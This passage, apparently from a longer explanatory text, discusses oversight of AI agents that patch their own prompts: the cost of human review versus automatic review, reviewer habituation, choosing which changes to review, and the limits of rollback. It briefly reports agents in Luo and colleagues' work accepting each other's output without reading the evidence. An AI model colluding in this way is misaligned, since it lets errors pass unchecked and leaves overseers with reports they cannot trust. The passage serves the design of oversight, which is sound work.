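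PROCTOR's loop accepts patches without human approval, but people can read its records and restore an old prompt. The shop could instead have a manager approve each change before it goes live, as clinicians did for Ash.

Automatic review of a patch uses few tokens compared with testing. In Wahi's hundred-case run, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing the patch took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. Human review is much slower. The whole cycle lasted fourteen minutes, so a person who spent fifteen minutes on each patch would roughly double its length, and reviewing fifty patches would take that person more than twelve hours.

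Reviewers may also start to approve by habit. If one patch in fifty is harmful, a manager who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets little feedback that anything is wrong. Luo and colleagues' agents faced a similar incentive when they accepted each other's work without reading the evidence. The experiments on acceptance gates used automatic rules instead of human reviewers, so they don't show how well people would do. A shop could measure this by occasionally adding a known bad edit to the queue, blocked from going live, and recording how often the manager catches it.

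It would also help if people reviewed only the changes that need it. A manager could skip a new line about courier delays but review anything that affects refunds, the checker, the tools or what the agents pass to each other. Someone still has to decide which changes to review, and an edit to the replier's summaries may look harmless but cause problems when combined with an edit to the checker. Reviewing the whole system every few weeks could catch some of these combinations.

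### Undoing a change

To undo a change, the shop needs a complete copy of the earlier system. That includes both prompts, the workflow code, the tool settings, any memory or skill files, and the name of the exact model version. The old prompt may behave differently if the provider has since updated the model. The shop should also store the metric and the judge's prompt, so that it can tell whether a later rise in the score came from better replies or more lenient scoring.

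Rollback also depends on detecting the problem. An automatic trigger can restore the old version when a measured quantity, such as the share of refunds outside the policy, crosses a limit. It won't respond to harm that nobody measures. If several edits went live together, reversing only the latest one may leave part of the cause in place.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that a rollback restores the configuration but can't undo irreversible actions in the outside world. If an agent runs on a bad prompt for two days and pays 300 improper refunds, restoring the old prompt won't bring the money back. The shop could reduce the loss by trying each new version on a small share of tickets and holding its refunds for a day, though some customers would then wait longer for money they are owed.
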